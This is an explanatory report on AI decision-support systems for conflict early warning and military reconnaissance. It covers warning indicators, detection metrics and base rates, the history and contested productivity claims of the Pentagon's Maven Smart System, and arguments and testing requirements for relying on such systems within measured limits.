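# AI for Early Crisis Detection and Battlefield Reconnaissance

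## What crisis detection and battlefield reconnaissance involve

Armed forces and governments use artificial intelligence (AI) in two related kinds of intelligence work. Crisis detection means finding signs that armed conflict or an attack is becoming likely. Reconnaissance means collecting and interpreting information on where forces are and what they are doing. In both cases, the software is usually a decision-support system, which gathers, analyses or ranks information for a person who makes the decision. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reports that militaries have had such systems since the 1970s, at first as large decision trees that specialists wrote by hand. Machine learning has since replaced many of the hand-written rules with models trained on data.

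In crisis detection, a foreign ministry might be watching a peaceful country whose government has postponed an election, whose president has dismissed a popular general, and whose neighbour has begun a military exercise near the border. The ministry has to decide whether to send a mediator, shift aid money or tell its citizens to leave. Mediation and aid take months to arrange, so it wants months of warning. Several ministries have bought or built tools for this. The German Federal Foreign Office created a data tool called PREVIEW, which PeaceLab (2021), a German blog on peace policy, described as part of a heavy investment in early warning. The Foreign Office and the defence ministry also fund the Center for Crisis Early Warning in Munich, whose researchers help both ministries predict crises. The Dutch foreign ministry uses ACLED conflict data for early warning and forecasting, according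 to ACLED.

The second task is battlefield reconnaissance. In another invented case, a headquarters believes that a mobile missile launcher is hiding somewhere along forty kilometres of wooded road. Two drones send back hours of video of tracks, barns and timber lorries under trees. Somebody has to find the few seconds when the launcher is visible, tell it from a lorry or a decoy, and get its position to the commander before the crew drives off, which may be only ten minutes later.

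### Warning before AI

Crisis detection grew out of what intelligence services call warning. From about 1948, US agencies listed the steps the Soviet Union might take before starting a war. Each step was called an indicator, something an adversary must do or would probably do first, such as calling up reservists or moving ammunition forward. A report that a step was under way was called an indication. Analysts compared these reports with the list and with what they knew of the adversary's habits, then judged whether an attack was likely.

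The lists helped, but nobody got a warning just by ticking off entries. Even a large mobilisation involves only a fraction of the entries on a long list, and collectors see only a fraction of those. Timing is even harder to judge. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia on 20–21 August 1968 had moved up to the border on 7–8 May and waited there. An analyst who announced an invasion in May would have been right about the preparations but would have seemed wrong for more than three months.

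Practitioners classify warnings by how far ahead they come, but they have never agreed on the boundaries. In *(Re)defining Warning*, Proctor (2023) found strategic warning described as "months to years" ahead and tactical warning as days to weeks. In older Cold War usage, tactical warning meant notice that the enemy had already opened hostilities, given at any time between the launch of an attack and its arrival. Proctor also found some agreement in the literature that a warning must be communicated, leave time to act, and persuade the recipient to act. He quotes John Bird, a former US national intelligence officer for warning, as saying that a late warning "is not warning, it is entertainment". Warnings that come too early are also harmful, because leaders stop listening.

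A warning has to persuade commanders to act, and this requirement is easy to underrate. Before the Chinese offensive in Korea in November 1950, US analysts warned that major Chinese intervention was likely, but no one ordered the advance towards the Yalu river to stop. Better sensors or a better model would have given commanders more evidence for a warning they already had and did not act on.

An alert threshold is the point at which the signs of a threat are strong enough for someone to raise an alert. Armed forces often set several thresholds that require different strengths of evidence. In May 2009, after North Korea tested a nuclear device and fired short-range missiles, the combined US and South Korean command raised its surveillance level, Watchcon, to two. *Allies Raise Surveillance Alert Level on N. Korea* (Jung, 2009) explains that this level denotes vital indications of a threat.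 The command also planned to send more reconnaissance. It left its combat alert level, Defcon, at four, according to *S. Korea, US Upgrade Alert After NK Threat* (The Korea Times, 2009). Increasing surveillance takes few resources and is reversible, so it makes sense to do it on weaker evidence than one would want before readying troops to fight.

### From sensor to commander, and where AI enters

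Kritz (2024) gives the standard US description of intelligence work as five phases: planning, collection, processing, analysis and dissemination. In the launcher case, staff decide what they need to know and where to look, and drones collect the video. Processing stabilises the video, attaches a location and marks the stretches worth watching. An analyst then works out what the objects in those stretches are and what they mean, and sends the result to the commander. The ministry follows the same phases, using embassy cables, news reports and economic statistics instead of video.

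AI enters this path at several points, with quite different kinds of software.

- Object detectors work in processing. These are trained models that mark and label things such as vehicles in an image or video, so that an analyst can look at forty marked clips in place of nine hours of road.
- Data fusion combines reports from different sensors and sources into one picture. A radio intercept, a radar track and a drone image may all concern the same launcher, and the software has to match them without counting one vehicle three times.
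- Forecasting models belong to analysis. From past conflicts and current data they produce a risk score or a probability for a place and a period.
- Language models translate, read and summarise reports, and draft briefings from them. They can therefore sit near the beginning of the path and also at its very end, where they affect the words that a decision-maker reads.

*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) sorts the forecasting models it examined into three groups. The first group scores countries for political instability, and a few vendors claim to do this two years ahead. The second estimates the outcome of an expected event, such as an election, over weeks or months. The third predicts where events will happen, such as where troops will go next, usually no more than about a week ahead and only for closely watched areas such as Ukraine or the Taiwan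 Strait. The paper recommends that analysts treat the output of any of these models as one data point, not as finished intelligence.

Commercial products often bundle several functions. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a platform from the US software company Palantir, which draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media. Separate models find objects in the images and extract names and places from the text. Palantir also claims that users can write rules which trigger a notification when the data satisfy them. That is an indicator list with the ticking automated, and the old difficulty of choosing the right indicators stays with the people who write the rules. (Palantir also builds the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled platform for combining intelligence data and managing targets.)

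### Detection, interpretation and decision

A claim that "the AI found the launcher" can cover three separate tasks. Detection is noticing that something is there, such as a long vehicle under the trees or six battalions that were not at the border last week. Interpretation is working out what it means. The vehicle may be a launcher, a decoy or a crane, and the battalions may be on exercise, trying to frighten a neighbour or about to invade. Decision is choosing what to do, which depends on things that no sensor measures, such as who lives nearby, what the law permits and how much harm a mistake would do.

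Good detection does not guarantee correct interpretation. *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (McClelland, 2011) describes two naval disasters in which crews detected an aircraft but misjudged it. In May 1987, the crew of the USS *Stark* tracked an Iraqi fighter in the Persian Gulf but did not judge it hostile. The fighter fired two missiles, which the ship's radar failed to pick up, and 37 sailors died. In July 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, a cruiser with far more sophisticated equipment, detected an airliner taking off from an Iranian airport, mistook it for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. McClelland suggests that the first disaster made commanders in the Gulf more willing to fire, which is plausible, though two events cannot prove it.

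The European Union's conflict early warning system separates statistical forecasting, expert review and the political choice of priorities. *The Power and Limits of Data for Peace* (Bressan, 2024) describes how each cycle begins with a statistical model, the Global Conflict Risk Index, that ranks countries by the probability of violence over the next one to four years. The model uses public data on factors such as repression, inequality, infant mortality and past conflict. It cannot account for very recent events, so staff add intelligence assessments and expert judgment. Senior managers then receive a list of 20 cases and choose ten priorities, weighing the EU's political interests and leverage as well as the risk. A country can therefore rank high in the model and still be left off the final list for reasons unrelated to the model's accuracy.

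For reconnaissance, Wood and colleagues make a related distinction between systems that process intelligence and systems that nominate targets. The same software error may occur in either, but a person given processed intelligence still has to use it to make a decision about force, while a nominated target is already framed as a decision that the person may only have to accept.

### How to measure whether a system is any good

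A detection system can produce four results. An alert is a hit if the event happens and a false alarm if it doesn't. If the event happens without an alert, the result is a miss. The fourth result is no alert and no event. The standard performance measures are ratios of the number of times each result occurs.

- Recall is the share of real events or objects that the system finds. McClelland calls it the hit rate.
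- Precision is the share of the system's alerts or detections that are right.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of cases with nothing to find in which the system raises an alert anyway.
- The base rate is how common the event or object is before any alert is considered.

People often confuse recall with precision, and the two differ greatly when events are rare. Suppose a hypothetical forecasting model covers 10,000 country-months (one country for one month each). Fifty of them, a base rate of 0.5%, contain an onset, the start of armed conflict in a place that had been at peace. The model has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

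| | Onset | No onset | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | about 498 | about 538 |
| No alert | 10 | about 9,452 | about 9,462 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Eighty per cent of 50 onsets gives 40 correct alerts. Five per cent of the 9,950 quiet months gives about 498 wrong ones. Of some 538 alerts, 40 are right, so precision is about 7%. With *r* for recall, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *b* for the base rate, the general formula is

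precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The model's precision is low mostly because onsets are rare. On a sample of 50 onsets and 50 quiet months, the same model would raise 40 correct alerts and two or three wrong ones, for a precision of about 94%. A vendor's test result can therefore mislead if the vendor doesn't give the mix of cases in the test.

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a collection of articles for CIA analysts, gives a military example of the same error in the chapter *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*. A pilot reports that a Cambodian fighter attacked him. Tests show that he identifies Cambodian and Vietnamese fighters correctly 80% of the time, but 85% of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese. In 100 such encounters, he will report 29 Cambodian aircraft and be right about 12 of them, or 41%. Most people who hear the story put the chance that his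 report is correct at 80%.

Overall accuracy doesn't help in judging the invented model. A model that never raised an alert would be useless, yet it would be right in 99.5% of country-months, compared with about 95% for the invented model.

Whether a precision of 7% is acceptable depends on what each alert triggers. Ten thousand country-months is roughly 170 countries over five years, so the ministry would see about nine alerts a month. If an analyst spends two days reading about the country after each alert, that is a reasonable use of time, because the alert has raised the chance of an onset from 0.5% to about 7%, and the alerts include four-fifths of all onsets. If each alert triggers an evacuation, the system is unusable within weeks. Bressan reports that the EU index's developers deliberately tuned it to err toward false alarms rather than underestimates, which is easier to defend when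 the first response to an alert is further study.

Most models produce a graded score, and users can set the threshold at which it triggers an alert. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more misses. McClelland argues that the choice of threshold reflects which error people fear more, and is separate from how well the system tells the two kinds of case apart. Researchers therefore often plot recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold and report the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. This number is useful for comparing models, but it ignores the base rate. A model with the recall and false-alarm rate in the example would normally score at least 0.87, yet 93% of its alerts would be false.

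Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a system gives and how often the events happen. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten of the country-months to which it gives a 10% risk should see an onset. Human analysts can be held to the same standard only if they use numbers. In one experiment Heuer describes, an analyst had written in an article that a cease-fire "could be broken within a week", meaning a chance of about 30%. A colleague who had helped him write the article took it to mean about 80%, and both had believed they agreed.

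A probability also needs a time period. Heuer writes that a risk of 5% a month becomes 60% over a year, which he gets by adding the monthly risks. If the months are independent, the correct figure is 46%. His point still holds, because the same danger can be described as "unlikely this month" and "close to even this year".

### Three views on how far to rely on such systems

Some people want armed forces and governments to rely on these systems widely and soon. Balakrishnan and colleagues make a version of this case. In April 2025 they conceded that no system could consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints, but they still urged the US and British services to invest heavily, because even a slightly earlier alert can leave time to act. Others would rely on the systems only within tested limits. Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, want commanders to set the time,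 place and context in which a system may be used, and to remember that "What will the enemy do?" has no certain answer. Still others argue that such systems must not set the pace of decisions, even when accurate, because leaders and commanders who match the software's speed may lose time they would have used to find a mistake or talk to the other side.

These views differ on questions of fact as much as on principle. The factual questions include whether models can forecast the onset of conflict in places that have been peaceful, and whether anything can warn of a particular attack. They also include whether object detectors work reliably despite weather, camouflage and unfamiliar equipment, and whether the stored intelligence behind a target is still accurate at the time of a strike. It also matters whether people check the software's output as they are supposed to, and whether leaders use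 the time gained from faster warning to think or simply act sooner.

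## The case for wide adoption

Supporters of wide adoption argue first that there are too few analysts. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones recorded more video than trained analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar, who told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. The Pentagon's drones and satellites collect far more imagery than Maxar's satellites.

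The data are also spread across too many places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the Pentagon's Project Maven from 2017 to 2021, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. His figures are an impression, but others share it. Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's Maven task force, told a Brussels audience, "We're drowning with data," according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*. Officials estimate that the Maven Smart System also processes about six million pages of text a day, Terrill reports in *Military Times*.

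Even an imperfect object detector can be useful, because often nobody would watch the video otherwise. Suppose drones bring back 1,000 hours of video, analysts have time to watch 100, and a missile launcher is visible in 20 half-minute clips. If the analysts pick clips at random, they will see about two of these. A detector with a recall of only 60% would flag 12. The analysts have time to check 12,000 clips, so they could review every alert even if the detector raised 12,000 and only those 12 were correct, a precision of 0.1%.

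Although the numbers are invented, they explain why supporters were not put off when more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. But if the detector never recognises launchers under one kind of camouflage net, analysts who watch only flagged clips will never see those launchers, while random viewing would turn up a few.

In *Sensing the Threat*, Shelby Pierson proposes that software do the initial detection by default and that staff justify any manual scanning. People would still interpret the results and make the decisions, much as radiologists diagnose after software has flagged a possible tumour. Pierson is a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles US satellite and aerial imagery. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US policy group focused on technological competition, published the paper, but she wrote it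 in a personal capacity and it does not represent the group's views. She says SCSP's own strategy, Offset-X, places sensing beside AI and autonomy at the foundation of how US forces should fight.

Pierson considers the technology mature and blames institutions for slow adoption. Approval rules prevent a model from being updated after purchase, and analysts build careers on personal judgment, so they have little reason to let a model do the first review. She also concedes that targeting may require telling a T-72 tank from a T-90, and that models go out of date as adversaries modify equipment. Those sound like technical problems as well as institutional ones.

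### Lives and rivals

Supporters also argue that people die when warning signs are missed. Kraus (2026) retells several examples in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of Project Maven. During one live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. After a US drone strike carried out without Maven killed ten civilians during the withdrawal from Kabul, a member of the Maven team wrote that they would have lived if Google had not delayed the project. Another team member, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken the shot.

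Only the raid is a real case of software finding what people missed, while the other two are guesses about what a better system would have done. A Google engineer who opposed the project complained that people who promise to save lives "don't really specify how". Kraus thinks this complaint goes too far, since software can clearly spot civilians whom people overlook. But he adds that easier targeting may lead commanders to order more strikes, and he thinks the net effect on civilian deaths is unclear.

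Competition is another argument for wide adoption. General Chris Donahue, who led the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps while it was using Maven to help Ukraine, told Manson that adversaries would make the choice for the United States. Pierson cites France in 1940, which had more tanks than Germany but lost in six weeks because Germany had organised its forces around radios and a new way of fighting.

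Pierson's modern example is China, where she writes that military and security organisations use computer vision for internal security and to watch borders, infrastructure and shipping. In the South China Sea, they combine satellite images with ship-tracking signals and coastal sensors. The software learns the normal pattern of traffic and flags vessels that loiter or change formation, along with new construction around disputed reefs and islands. She concedes that individual Chinese systems may be less sophisticated than American ones, but China has spread them across many levels of command and connected them to the systems that commanders use. Pierson is an advocate who relies on open-source reporting. Her account is reasonable evidence that China is adopting such tools, but because she gives no figures for how often the flags are right, it is weak evidence that they work well there.

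### Project Maven from 2017 to 2026

Project Maven began with a modest demonstration, for which one of Cukor's colleagues paid a San Francisco start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. That impressed Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, who approved the project in April 2017. By the end of the year the team was running algorithms on drone video in Somalia. According to Kraus, the special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it. A contractor helped improve it, and by 2018 Maven was in use at more than 60 sites.

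In 2018 Google employees discovered that their company was supplying Project Maven and protested, and Google decided not to renew its contract. Google's algorithms stayed in use in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another firm then maintained them until Apple bought that firm in early 2020 and stopped the work. Palantir did a different job from Google, although people often describe it as Google's replacement. Google supplied algorithms that found objects, while Palantir, which started on a prototype in 2018, built the platform on which users see those detections alongside other data. That platform became the Maven Smart System.

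The 18th Airborne Corps began testing Maven for targeting in 2020. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for CSET, describes how developers revised the platform in 90-day cycles tied to a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the corps used Maven to find what it called "points of interest" and passed them to Ukrainian forces. It passed on 70 on some days and 267 on the record day.

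The Pentagon awarded Palantir a Maven contract worth up to $480 million in 2024 and raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion in May 2025. On 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record (an approved programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget) by the end of September. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), which reprints a Reuters report, quotes his aim of making "AI-enabled decision-making" the "cornerstone of our strategy". On 22 September, Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, still described the change as directed by Feinberg, not as complete. Harper also cites a Pentagon official who said Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September.

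The defence publisher Janes reported that NATO finalised the purchase of its own version of the Maven Smart System in March 2025. NATO (2026) announced that this version had reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026. Rozouvan, in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, explains that it had met all the requirements of NATO's operational command and earned security accreditation for classified networks. These are substantial requirements for military software, but meeting them does not show how often the system labels a vehicle correctly.

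A new licence that took effect on 1 October 2026 lets authorised people throughout the US Marine Corps open Maven Smart System accounts. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, reports that it covers units at every level, now including the reserves. The previous licence covered only certain commands, on one secret network. Terrill writes that some 5,500 Marines had used Maven in the month before an August training summit, and that the Corps had already replaced its manual situation reports with a Maven application. Some users are therefore filing routine reports, so a growing number of users doesn't show that more people rely on Maven to find targets.

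Poland followed on 27 November 2026 with a five-year agreement worth about $300 million, according to CNA's *Poland signs contract with Palantir worth $300 million over 5 years*. Defence24's *Poland turns to Palantir* identifies the software as Maven and quotes the defence minister calling it the "most mature and operationally proven solution" that met Poland's needs. Other European governments are moving away from Palantir. Clubic's *Alors que l'Europe cherche des alternatives souveraines, la Pologne mise sur Palantir* relays reports that Denmark has suspended talks about Maven and that Spain will let a Palantir intelligence contract lapse, while the Dutch forces want a European alternative by 2028. They are more concerned about dependence on American software than about accuracy.

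### What a user sees and does

In the earlier example of a missile launcher hidden along a wooded road, staff at a headquarters with Maven would work from a shared map that combines many feeds. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson's reporting.

1. A computer-vision model finds a long vehicle in the drone video and draws a yellow box around it. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* adds that blue outlines mark friendly forces and areas that forces must not strike.
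2. An analyst checks the label. On the same screen, the analyst can see whether radar or intercepted signals also point to a launcher at that spot.
3. If the analyst judges the vehicle to be a launcher, a user can select it as a target and send a request up the chain of command for approval.
4. The software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could reach it. Users compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel.
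5. Once a user has ordered the strike, the staff watch the result through the same feeds and store the damage assessment.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says that this sequence used to take eight or nine separate systems, and people moved detections between them by hand. Much of the gain may therefore come from connecting databases and approval forms, which needs no machine learning. Users can also choose which algorithms to run. Probasco found that operators in the 18th Airborne Corps switched some off when they noticed the accuracy dropping. Palantir, which sells the system, stresses that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets.

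Language models let users ask the system questions in ordinary language. Sean Batir, a former Maven chief technology officer at the NGA, told Manson that the models can find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible responses. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) says that commanders can ask for lists of radar stations or missile batteries ranked by importance, and that after a strike the system can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Other tools work on documents that users upload, or help staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies.

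Until 2026 the US version depended on Claude, a language model from Anthropic. Anthropic then refused to let the Pentagon put the model to "any lawful use", because it wanted to keep its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk and required its contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that relying on a single AI vendor had been a weakness, since connecting another model to classified networks takes a lot of work. NATO's version supports models from Mistral and Meta, among others.

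### Testing the productivity claims

In the best-known claim, Probasco wrote that the 18th Airborne Corps's targeting cell, with about 20 people, had matched the performance of the cell used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. CSIS calls this the most striking public measure of Maven's gains. Probasco's study drew on interviews between June 2023 and February 2024 and a visit to one development exercise. It was about how the army and its contractors built the system, and it doesn't define "performance" or give a method for measuring it.

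The comparison is between an exercise, in which soldiers in Scarlet Dragon fired at practice targets, and a war, in which the 2003 cell faced a real enemy. It is also unclear who is counted in the 20. Probasco saw several company engineers working beside the soldiers during exercises, and at least 21 companies took part in development. A large saving in staff is still quite plausible, since the older process involved a lot of copying between systems. The hundred-to-one ratio is much less certain, and even if it were exact, it would not measure how many targets either cell got wrong.

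A related figure changed meaning as people repeated it. Army leaders told Probasco's team that they hoped units would make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. By March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, the NGA's director was saying that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Software can produce recommendations at that rate without anyone considering them. If 20 people did nothing but review them, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

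Manson also quotes an unnamed NGA official who credits computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase. CSIS repeats both figures without giving a baseline or describing the task. It also concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but offers no error rates to support this.

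The figures from the Iran war are larger. The US air and missile campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026, and three counts of the targets it struck have circulated.

| Period | Targets struck | Who gave the figure | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | more than 1,000 | CSIS, without naming who counted | 1,000 |
| First 96 hours | more than 2,000 | Defense Department officials, in Terrill | 500 |
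| First 38 days | more than 13,000 | The White House, in Klare | about 340 |

If the counts are roughly right, the pace of strikes fell to about a third of its opening level after the first day and stayed there. Planners may have prepared many of the opening targets before the war, which could explain the drop. If so, the first day is a poor test of how fast Maven's users can find new targets. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are ready. CSIS describes the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which implies an earlier limit of about 100 targets a day, but it doesn't explain the reason for that limit. Tom's Hardware, citing another outlet, says Maven enabled the "processing" of 1,000 targets, which is not the same as striking them.

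The Pentagon and the White House were also counting the results of their own campaign. The White House said that all 13,000 targets struck were legitimate military targets, while *The New York Times* and others reported visible destruction of civilian facilities. A count of targets struck doesn't show whether the intelligence was right, and it would include the girls' school at Minab, where a strike on the first day killed more than 170 people.

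## The case for reliance within tested limits

Analysts who favour tested limits want reliance on each AI system to depend on its measured error rate for each task. They expect the software to help when the task is narrow, the data fit the task, and users know when to doubt the results.

CSET has published the main statements of this view. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) opens with King Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to attack Persia and was told he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and destroyed his own. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to commanders who coordinate several units, their supplies and their artillery targets. Probasco and colleagues do not oppose adoption in either work. They accept that software can combine information far faster than a staff can, and they ask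 when a commander should believe the result.

Wood and colleagues point out that an objection to one kind of military AI often does not hold for another, which is a reason to decide separately whether to rely on each system. Maven alone contains many models. Testers can measure how often one vehicle detector misses launchers in drone video of leafless woodland, but there is no useful answer to whether Maven as a whole can be trusted.

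### Scope, data and people

Scope means what a system is for and where it is supposed to work. A tool that calculates which ground an observer, such as a sniper, can see from a given point has a narrow scope, and anyone can check its answer by standing at that point. Software that interprets overhead images has a wider scope, and the 2025 report illustrates the risk with a model that finds flooded buildings. If developers trained it on images of Houston, it would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. This problem is called distribution shift. It could also cause a launcher detector trained on desert video to fail over a wooded road, and its users might not notice.

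How reliable AI can be for warning depends on what it is predicting. Physical laws govern a ballistic missile in flight, so software can predict where it will land. Weather also follows physical laws, and instruments have recorded it in great detail, yet forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead. Nobody has comparable laws or measurements for a government's decision to attack.

Some of that uncertainty would remain even with unlimited data. Probasco and colleagues compare it to flipping a fair coin, where many flips can establish that the chance of heads is 50% but not how the next flip will land. When Soviet units moved up to the Czechoslovak border in May 1968, even a perfect reading of the preparations could have supported only a probability of invasion, because Soviet leaders did not make their final decision until mid-August.

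Language models are harder to keep within tested limits because users can type any question into a chat window. The 2024 paper describes early demonstrations of an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, proposes plans and sends commands to a drone. Developers may have tested only some of those tasks, but the user sees the same window for all of them. A model that summarises reports may be safe enough for a trained intelligence officer, but the 2025 report argues against giving the same tool to a senior commander who lacks the background to notice a missed indicator or an invented fact.

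The second part of the framework is data, which in reconnaissance often reflect where the sensors were. Suppose one drone circles the northern ten kilometres of the launcher's road for a week, while the rest of the road gets a single pass. Most of the suspected launchers on the map will be in the north, and staff may wrongly conclude that the enemy has concentrated them there. Adversaries also hide their rarest equipment, so developers have few images of the vehicles that matter most. Simulated images can fill part of this gap, because engineers understand how a vehicle looks to a sensor and can check simulated images against real ones.

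Data for crisis warning are scarcer, and the same remedy isn't available. Probasco and colleagues note that past uprisings number in the hundreds at most. Social media posts overrepresent some groups, and a model built for one dialect of Arabic may be inaccurate for another. Simulation doesn't help much, because nobody understands how grievances turn into an uprising well enough to model it. The paper concludes that AI is less useful than traditional intelligence analysis where observations are this scarce. That seems right for a surprise attack by a particular state, but it is less obvious for civil conflict, where researchers can at least pool records from many countries.

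The third part is people, and in reconnaissance the main worry is automation bias. Experiments have measured it, and the 2025 report describes it as well documented for the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems. Organisations can make it worse. The 2024 paper cites reporting that staff checked the output of two Israeli targeting systems, Lavender and the Gospel, extensively before October 2023 and much less afterwards. "We didn't go through them one by one," one source said. The Israeli military describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. If the reporting is right, a change of policy removed the safeguard of human checking, which no test of the software would have revealed.

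The 2024 paper compares two ways of wording the same crisis warning. A system could display "there is a 90% chance of an uprising", or it could state that unrest followed within a given number of weeks in 90% of past cases with the same indicators. The paper favors the second wording because it describes past evidence and leaves the forecast to the reader. That wording is better, but it should also include the number of cases. If unrest followed in 9 cases out of 10, the long-run rate could plausibly be between about 60% and 98%. With 900 out of 1,000, the range is about 88% to 92%. The reader also has to judge whether today's country resembles the earlier ones. A language model can make this harder by inventing a persuasive reason for its answer, and the paper cites research in which such explanations led people to accept more wrong recommendations.

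### Limits that a commander can set

After commanders set limits on a system's use, CSET wants them to adjust or withdraw the system as conditions change. The US Navy already does something similar with its Close-in Weapon System, a gun that defends ships against missiles. Crews may let the gun fire on its own only under strict conditions. Under CSET's proposal, operators would train before using decision-support systems, and those involved in lethal decisions might have to pass an examination. Commanders would also certify whole units repeatedly, since a good operator can still work in a badly organised headquarters.

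A headquarters that has cut its targeting cell because software does most of the work can't quickly return to manual methods if the software is withdrawn. To keep that option, a commander has to retain enough trained people and make them practise without the software, which uses up some of the savings that justified buying it.

### What testing would have to show

The CSET works call in general terms for careful tests under different operating conditions and for assessments that are "frequent if not continuous". For reconnaissance, the first requirement is to report results separately by terrain, season, sensor and type of target.

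| Conditions | Launchers in test | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, summer | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| Woodland, summer | 150 | 90 | 60% |
| Woodland, winter, under nets | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 860 | 86% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise a recall of 86%, but staff searching the wooded road in winter should expect a figure closer to 20%. That row includes only 50 launchers, so the true figure could plausibly be between 11% and 33%. Staff also need the false-alarm rate for winter woodland, measured on video that contains barns and timber lorries but no launcher.

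Detailed results need a lot of data. If a detector finds every one of *n* launchers in a test, its true miss rate *p* could still be as high as the value at which such a perfect run has a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Testers would therefore need to show the detector about 300 launchers, without a miss, to support a claim that it misses fewer than 1% under one set of conditions. Four terrains, four seasons, three sensors and five target types make 240 combinations, which would require about 72,000 launchers and other targets. No armed force is likely to collect that many examples of rare enemy equipment. Testers will have to combine some conditions, use stand-in vehicles for others, and list the combinations they have not tested. That list may be the most useful page in the report, because a commander can use it to check whether the test results cover the conditions at hand.

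A second requirement is an opponent who adapts. A crew that loses launchers to a detector will change its nets, parking places or decoys. A realistic test would show a team of soldiers the detector's results after each round, let them hide the launchers again, and report recall for every round. If recall falls from 80% to 30% by the fourth round, the 80% figure applies at best to the opening days of a war.

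Testers also need to repeat the tests after every model update. Suppose the old version finds 85 of 100 test launchers and the new one finds 88. The new version may have found ten that the old one missed, but missed seven that the old one found. If all seven were under the same kind of net, units looking for launchers under that net are worse off with the new model, despite its higher total. With Maven's 90-day revision cycles, a full field trial for each version would have been impractical. Rerunning a fixed set of stored images takes far less time, and testers can save field trials for larger changes.

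Investigators need logs that let them trace an error. After a mistaken strike on a timber lorry, they would want the original video, the model version, the label and score, the alert threshold, the other reports that the software had combined with the detection, and a record of what the analyst saw and changed. Without these, they can't tell whether the cause was a bad label, a wrong position or a hurried approval. Alert logs can be used to find false alarms but not misses, so to estimate misses, staff also have to save and watch a random sample of the video that the detector did not flag.

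Probasco and colleagues recommend storing incident reports centrally and making some of them public. Publication would help other users avoid the same mistake, and it might make it easier to convince a rival government that a software failure was not an attack. In April 2025 the Pentagon was still developing its process for documenting AI incidents.

### What official rules require

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, already requires some of these tests for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. It calls for realistic testing, including against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures, and requires software to be tested again after changes. It also requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

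Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. This distinction can be odd in practice. The directive covers a missile that picks its own target from a group of vehicles but not a program that ranks the same vehicles for an analyst, even if both use the same object detector.

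The law of war still applies to a strike that begins with such a list. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, whatever software they used to find it. Several political commitments on military AI in general also cover decision support. Governments that endorse the 2023 Political Declaration, a US initiative, agree to define each system's uses clearly, test it for those uses throughout its life, and train people to resist automation bias. NATO's AI strategy, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, includes similar principles on reliability and adds that people should be able to trace how a system reached its result. None of these commitments is legally binding or sets a maximum error rate.

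Wider agreements are even vaguer. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution affirming that international law applies to military AI at every stage of a system's life. The 2024 REAIM summit in Seoul, one of a series of intergovernmental summits on responsible military AI, produced a "Blueprint for Action" under which people remain responsible for the effects of these systems. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only about a third of the governments present endorsed the final text, and the United States and China did not.

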